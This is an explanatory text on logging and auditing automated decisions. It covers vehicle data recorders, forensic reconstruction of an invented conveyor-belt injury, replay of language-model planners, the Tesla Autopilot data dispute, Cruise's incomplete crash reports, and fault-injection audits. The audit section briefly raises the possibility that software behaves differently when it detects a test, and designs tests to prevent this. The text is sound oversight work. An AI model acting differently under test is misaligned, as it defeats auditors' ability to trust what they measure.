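The data storage system under UN Regulation No. 157 shows whether the car or the driver was in control, which settles a common dispute after a crash. It doesn't have to store what the car perceived. Its time stamps may be off by up to one second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres. If several events share a time stamp, the system must preserve their order. A note in the regulation suggests capacity for 2,500 entries, which covers roughly six months of use. The newer UN rules for driverless vehicles require the manufacturer to monitor cars in service, which takes more data than this, since there may be no driver to ask.

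US law doesn't require cars to have an event data recorder, but it regulates what the recorder stores if they do. The original minimum was five seconds of data from before the crash, at two readings a second. A rule of December 2024 raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second and, as issued, gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply. The required data doesn't include whether an automated system was driving. If a front airbag deploys, the recorder must lock the data against overwriting, a precaution missing from the robot recorder's draft.

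### Privacy and trade secrets

A record that names the approver, the answer time and the number of refusals also measures the approver's work. If operators expect a manager to use the record against them, they may answer faster or avoid refusing, which makes the evidence less reliable. In Germany, a works council has a say before an employer introduces equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A site could store a pseudonym in the record and keep the list of names with someone who releases a name only after an incident.

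European law is stricter for cars. The event data recorder, compulsory in all new cars since July 2024, may not store anything that identifies the individual vehicle or its owner. This protects drivers' privacy, but it also means the recorder cannot serve as an authorisation record, which is meant to answer questions about a named person's decision.

Data protection law may also require the site to delete a picture or a name after a time, while a tamper-evident log depends on nobody deleting entries. The site can meet both requirements if the log holds only a hash and the personal data sits in separate storage. The hash must include a random number, because otherwise anyone could hash the names of all 40 operators and see which one matches. Deleting the personal data and the random number then leaves the tree intact and a hash that reveals nothing. Blurring a bystander's face is harder to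 handle, because the altered picture no longer matches its hash, so someone trusted must first compare it with the original.

Suppliers object to sharing records because prompts, models and production rates can be trade secrets. A fingerprint of the planner's model file lets an investigator confirm which version ran without receiving the file, but rerunning the decision requires the file itself. The contract should therefore oblige the supplier to keep old versions or deposit them with a third party.

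A Merkle tree lets a company disclose one log entry and prove that it is genuine without showing the others, so the company can disclose only the entries that favour it. An investigator should therefore ask for every entry between two positions in the log, for example all 3,000 from the minute before the belt started, because a missing position is then obvious.

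## Reconstructing a decision after an incident

Suppose the belt in restart R-20931, the invented example from the authorisation record, caught a technician's hand. An auditor would have to find out why the belt moved, whether the approval for the restart was sound, and whether refusing it would have prevented the injury. The order of the work matters because an early mistake can destroy evidence needed later.

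### From the emergency stop back to the approval

Once the technician is safe, the auditor disconnects the station's computers from outside networks so that nobody can update or wipe them remotely. The auditor then copies their storage without starting their normal software, because starting it may overwrite the areas where deleted files survive. The auditor hashes each copy in front of the site's engineers and the technician's representative, and then works only on the copies. Requests to preserve data held elsewhere should go out the same day, because a security camera may overwrite its recordings within a week.

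Next, the auditor verifies the log up to the last tree head that the outside witness countersigned before the injury. Later entries are weaker evidence. The auditor also looks for gaps in the PLC's numbering and compares the drive's count of motor starts with the log.

To align the clocks, the auditor needs an event that two recordings share. Suppose a security camera on a separate network shows the belt's first movement at 08:14:23.9. The drive measured motor current at 08:14:21.3, so the camera's clock is about 2.6 seconds ahead of the station's. When the camera shows the technician reaching over the belt at 08:14:16.0, the station's clock read about 08:14:13.4. One shared event is enough for a few seconds of video, but for a whole shift the auditor needs a second event to check whether the clocks drift apart.

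With a common time, the auditor can set what happened beside what the system knew.

| Station time | In the hall | In the station's records |
|---|---|---|
| 08:13:58.6 | Belt clear | Camera 2 takes frame 48112 |
| 08:14:00.0 | Belt clear | Planner proposes RESUME |
| 08:14:02.0 | Belt clear | Proposal and frame appear on the operator's screen |
| 08:14:13.4 | Technician reaches over the belt | Nothing new |
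| 08:14:21.0 | Hand still there | Operator 17 confirms |
| 08:14:21.015 | Hand still there | PLC executes RESUME |

The picture on the screen was 22.4 seconds old when the operator confirmed, and it showed the gripper instead of the place where the technician reached in. The operator was at the line panel, so the auditor should stand there and check whether a person can see that place.

The fifth step is to find the rule or person that approved the restart. All three conditions in policy version 12 held. The log lists operator 17, but this proves only that someone used that operator's login. As in the Austin school-bus case, the last person to answer is the easiest to find. The auditor also has to ask who wrote version 12 and why it had no condition about people near the belt.

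### Replaying the decision

A replay runs the recorded inputs through the recorded versions of the software. The release check is an ordinary program, so its replay should match the original result exactly. The auditor has to give it the recorded times, because it would refuse everything as too old if it used the current time. If version 12 of the check then refuses a restart that the log shows as allowed, either the record lacks an input or a different version was running at the time.

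A learned planner is harder to replay, for several reasons:

- A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and usually draws one at random. If it proposes a restart in 90% of draws, one replay in ten will differ from the original.
- Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling.
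- The record may lack something the model received, such as the supplier's hidden instructions or the result of a database query.
- The supplier may have changed or retired the model.

Rounding differences can change a language model's entire answer. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reported in 2025 that it had put the same question to a model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and received 80 different answers. After the company rewrote the calculations so that other requests no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. A site can make this change only if it runs the planner on its own computers. Tiny differences can also change whether a classifier's score passes the gate, since 0.9500004 passes a limit of 0.95 and 0.9499998 fails it.

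If the record holds the planner's complete response, it already shows what the planner proposed. Replays help the auditor find out why, and many are better than one. Suppose the planner proposes RESUME in 184 of 200 replays, but in only 11 of 200 when the auditor changes the label from "gripper open" to "gripper closed". The label clearly influenced the proposal, even though no single replay proves it. If 300 replays never produce the recorded proposal, the auditor should suspect a missing input or the wrong model version before attributing the mismatch to chance.

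The last step is to test what would have happened if the operator had refused. The belt would have stayed still at 08:14:21, but the planner might have proposed the restart again. If it usually does so 15 seconds after a refusal, and the technician needed 40 seconds to free the part, the second request would have appeared while the technician's hand was still over the belt. A refusal would then have prevented the injury only if it also held back new proposals, or if the operator had gone to look. Where the effect of a refusal is less obvious, the auditor can simulate it, after checking that the simulation reproduces the actual incident.

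Knowing the outcome makes the right decision look obvious, so the auditor should judge the operator separately, by what the operator could see at the time.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The procedure assumes that the auditor can get the data, which took more than five years in a Florida lawsuit against Tesla. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on hit a parked car in Key Largo, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, said he had looked away to pick up a dropped phone.

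According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), a Tesla car normally compiles a "snapshot" of data after a crash and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make a video of what the car's systems detected, processed and commanded. Tesla's servers file the data under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip.

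The plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla found camera video and diagnostic logs, but its search for the two identifiers returned no snapshot, and it concluded that the car had never sent one. The search relied on an index, so it would also have returned nothing if a snapshot had arrived and later lost its index entry.

The car's own computers, which the Florida Highway Patrol had kept, held the evidence that settled the question. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how that evidence was nearly lost. After uploading the snapshot, the car automatically marked its local copy for deletion. About two months later, a police investigator took the computers to a Tesla service centre. The technician testified that he never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla later withdrew that testimony because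 the unit had transmitted data during the visit. In 2024 Tesla proposed switching it on to check its contents. An expert for the plaintiffs explained that switching it on would start automatic processes, possibly including software updates, in the same storage as the snapshot.

The plaintiffs instead worked from a forensic copy. In October 2024, a specialist known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking such computers apart, found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. The plaintiffs then produced their own video, which shows the car detecting a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet while planning a path through the spot where the couple stood.

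Tesla had therefore held the record, and until then only Tesla could easily read it. Outsiders couldn't test the company's statement that it had no snapshot until they got hold of a computer in police custody and found someone who could decode its data. This may not work again, because greentheonly told the newspaper that Tesla has since tightened access and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

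The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy the data. A Tesla software engineer and manager testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the copy on its central database. Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless found insufficient evidence in April 2025 that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or deliberately tried to destroy it. She called its failure to find the data in time negligent, made it pay the plaintiffs' related costs, and refused to decide the case against it as punishment. A judge in a separate Florida lawsuit found in October 2025 that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two court orders to produce records (order quoted in CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla had delivered 123,000 pages of testing documents that July, after earlier deliveries that lacked the requested reports.

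In August 2025 the Benavides jury found Tesla 33% responsible and liable for $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Both sides used the recovered data. Tesla's lawyer told the jurors it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car failed to warn the driver. The data could establish what the car detected, but the jury had to decide who was to blame.

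Tesla argued in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) that accusations of a cover-up had swayed the jury. It pointed out that Bloom had ruled the handling of the data irrelevant to punitive damages, but still let the plaintiffs present it in closing as a sign of guilt. Tesla also quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press that the jurors saw the punitive damages as a response to the cover-up. That is an outsider's guess, but if Tesla is right, the company lost more money by failing to find a record that its own lawyer called "amazingly helpful" than it did because of what the record contained.

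Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Stempel, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other groups asked that court to reverse the judgment; the Chamber's filing is the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. In September, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs had urged the court to let the verdict stand.

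### What Cruise left out

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a record it could read of an incident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The software didn't detect her underneath, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024) describes what Cruise told NHTSA about the crash. In a video call the next morning, Cruise employees described the crash but not the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report, which NHTSA required to describe events before, during and after the crash.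 The report omitted the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the crash. Cruise had given NHTSA a copy of the full video on the same day as the first report.

Nobody had altered the video, so a tamper-evident log would not have exposed the omission. Once the regulator had the file, it could check the written account independently, but only if someone watched the whole video and compared the two. A report form could make this easier by including a row for every movement the vehicle made until it was finally parked, with start and end times. Cruise's omission would then have been a missing row, which anyone could have found by checking the form against wheel-speed data.

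California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash. Liedtke (2024) reported the following January that the Justice Department was investigating. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November 2024 Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years, provided that Cruise cooperate, run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business that December, citing the time and money it would need.

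The dragging also illustrates the refusal test well. If a rule had kept the car still after a collision until someone had looked underneath, the pedestrian would still have been hit, but the car would not have dragged her. Her injuries therefore depended on two separate decisions to move, and an authorisation record should have an entry for each.

Records that the company doesn't control make omissions easier to find. After a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, investigators used footage from a school surveillance camera as well as the car's cameras, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). An outside camera can confirm who moved and when, but it doesn't record what the software detected.

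### Auditing before anything goes wrong

A fault-injection audit can find such gaps before anyone is injured. The auditor deliberately feeds the gate bad evidence and counts what gets through. The motor has no power during the tests, and the gate receives no sign that a command is a test, in case the software treats tests differently. The auditor keeps a separate list of the test commands so that nobody later mistakes them for real ones.

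The auditor also needs a rule for what counts as a wrong release. Or's rule counts an authorisation as a failure if the action was invalid in the actual state of the world or if the evidence was insufficient to justify it. A restart released without a gripper label is a failure even if the gripper happened to be open. Without the second condition, lucky releases would make the gate look more reliable than it is.

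These invented results come from a gate that rechecks the context store just before release.

| What the auditor injected | Trials | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, valid restarts | 1,000 | – | 12 |
| Gripper label missing | 300 | 0 | – |
| Forged label with an invalid signature | 300 | 0 | – |
| Hour-old label with a new time stamp | 300 | 300 | – |
| Pause that reaches the store up to 40 ms late | 300 | 21 | – |

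The hour-old label always passes, so one trial would have been enough to find the fault. The copying program probably stamps each label with the time of copying instead of the time of the picture. The late pauses pass in 7% of trials, which suggests a timing gap that a check in the PLC would close. The overall rate of 321 wrong releases in 1,200 trials (27%) is not meaningful, because the auditor chose how many trials of each kind to run. The 12 wrong refusals matter too, because at 1,000 restarts a month staff would meet about 12 a month, and each gives them a reason to use the drive's keypad.

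The audit should also test whether staff can retrieve a record. The auditor picks a few past restarts at random and asks staff to produce the full authorisation record for each within a day. If a supplier's server stores part of the record, the auditor can compare the confirmations the server sent with the entries in its index. A confirmed upload with no index entry is the kind of mismatch that took years to discover in the Tesla case.

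### What 300 traced restarts prove

To check approvals in ordinary operation, the auditor takes a random sample of restarts from the drive's own record of motor starts and tries to trace each one back to a valid approval. The gate's log is unsuitable for sampling because it omits any start that bypassed the gate. Tracing from approvals to motor starts finds approved restarts that never took place.

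Suppose all 300 sampled restarts can be traced to an approval. If the true share of restarts without one is p, the chance of finding none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 300, that chance is 4.9% if p is 1% and smaller if p is higher, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. The same limit applies to the accident rate after 300 restarts without an accident. For a sample without gaps, the limit is approximately 3/n.

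| Restarts traced | Gaps found | True gap rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

At 12,000 restarts a year, a rate just under 1% means nearly 120 restarts without an approval. The average can also obscure gaps among the dangerous restarts, which follow a jam. Only about 360 of the 12,000 are of this kind, so a sample of 300 would contain about nine. Even if all nine had clean traces, that would show only that fewer than about 28% of restarts after jams have a gap, so it is better to trace all 360.

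The calculation assumes that nobody could prepare for the sample. The auditor should therefore obtain a countersigned tree head before drawing the random numbers, so that nobody can add a missing approval once the sample is known. The result applies only to the period sampled, because a later update to the gate may change the rate.

Restart R-20931 would have passed this trace because its record names an approver and every condition in the policy held. The auditor should therefore also compare the security camera's recording with the stored screen image for some of the sampled restarts, and count how often someone was near the belt but not shown on the screen.
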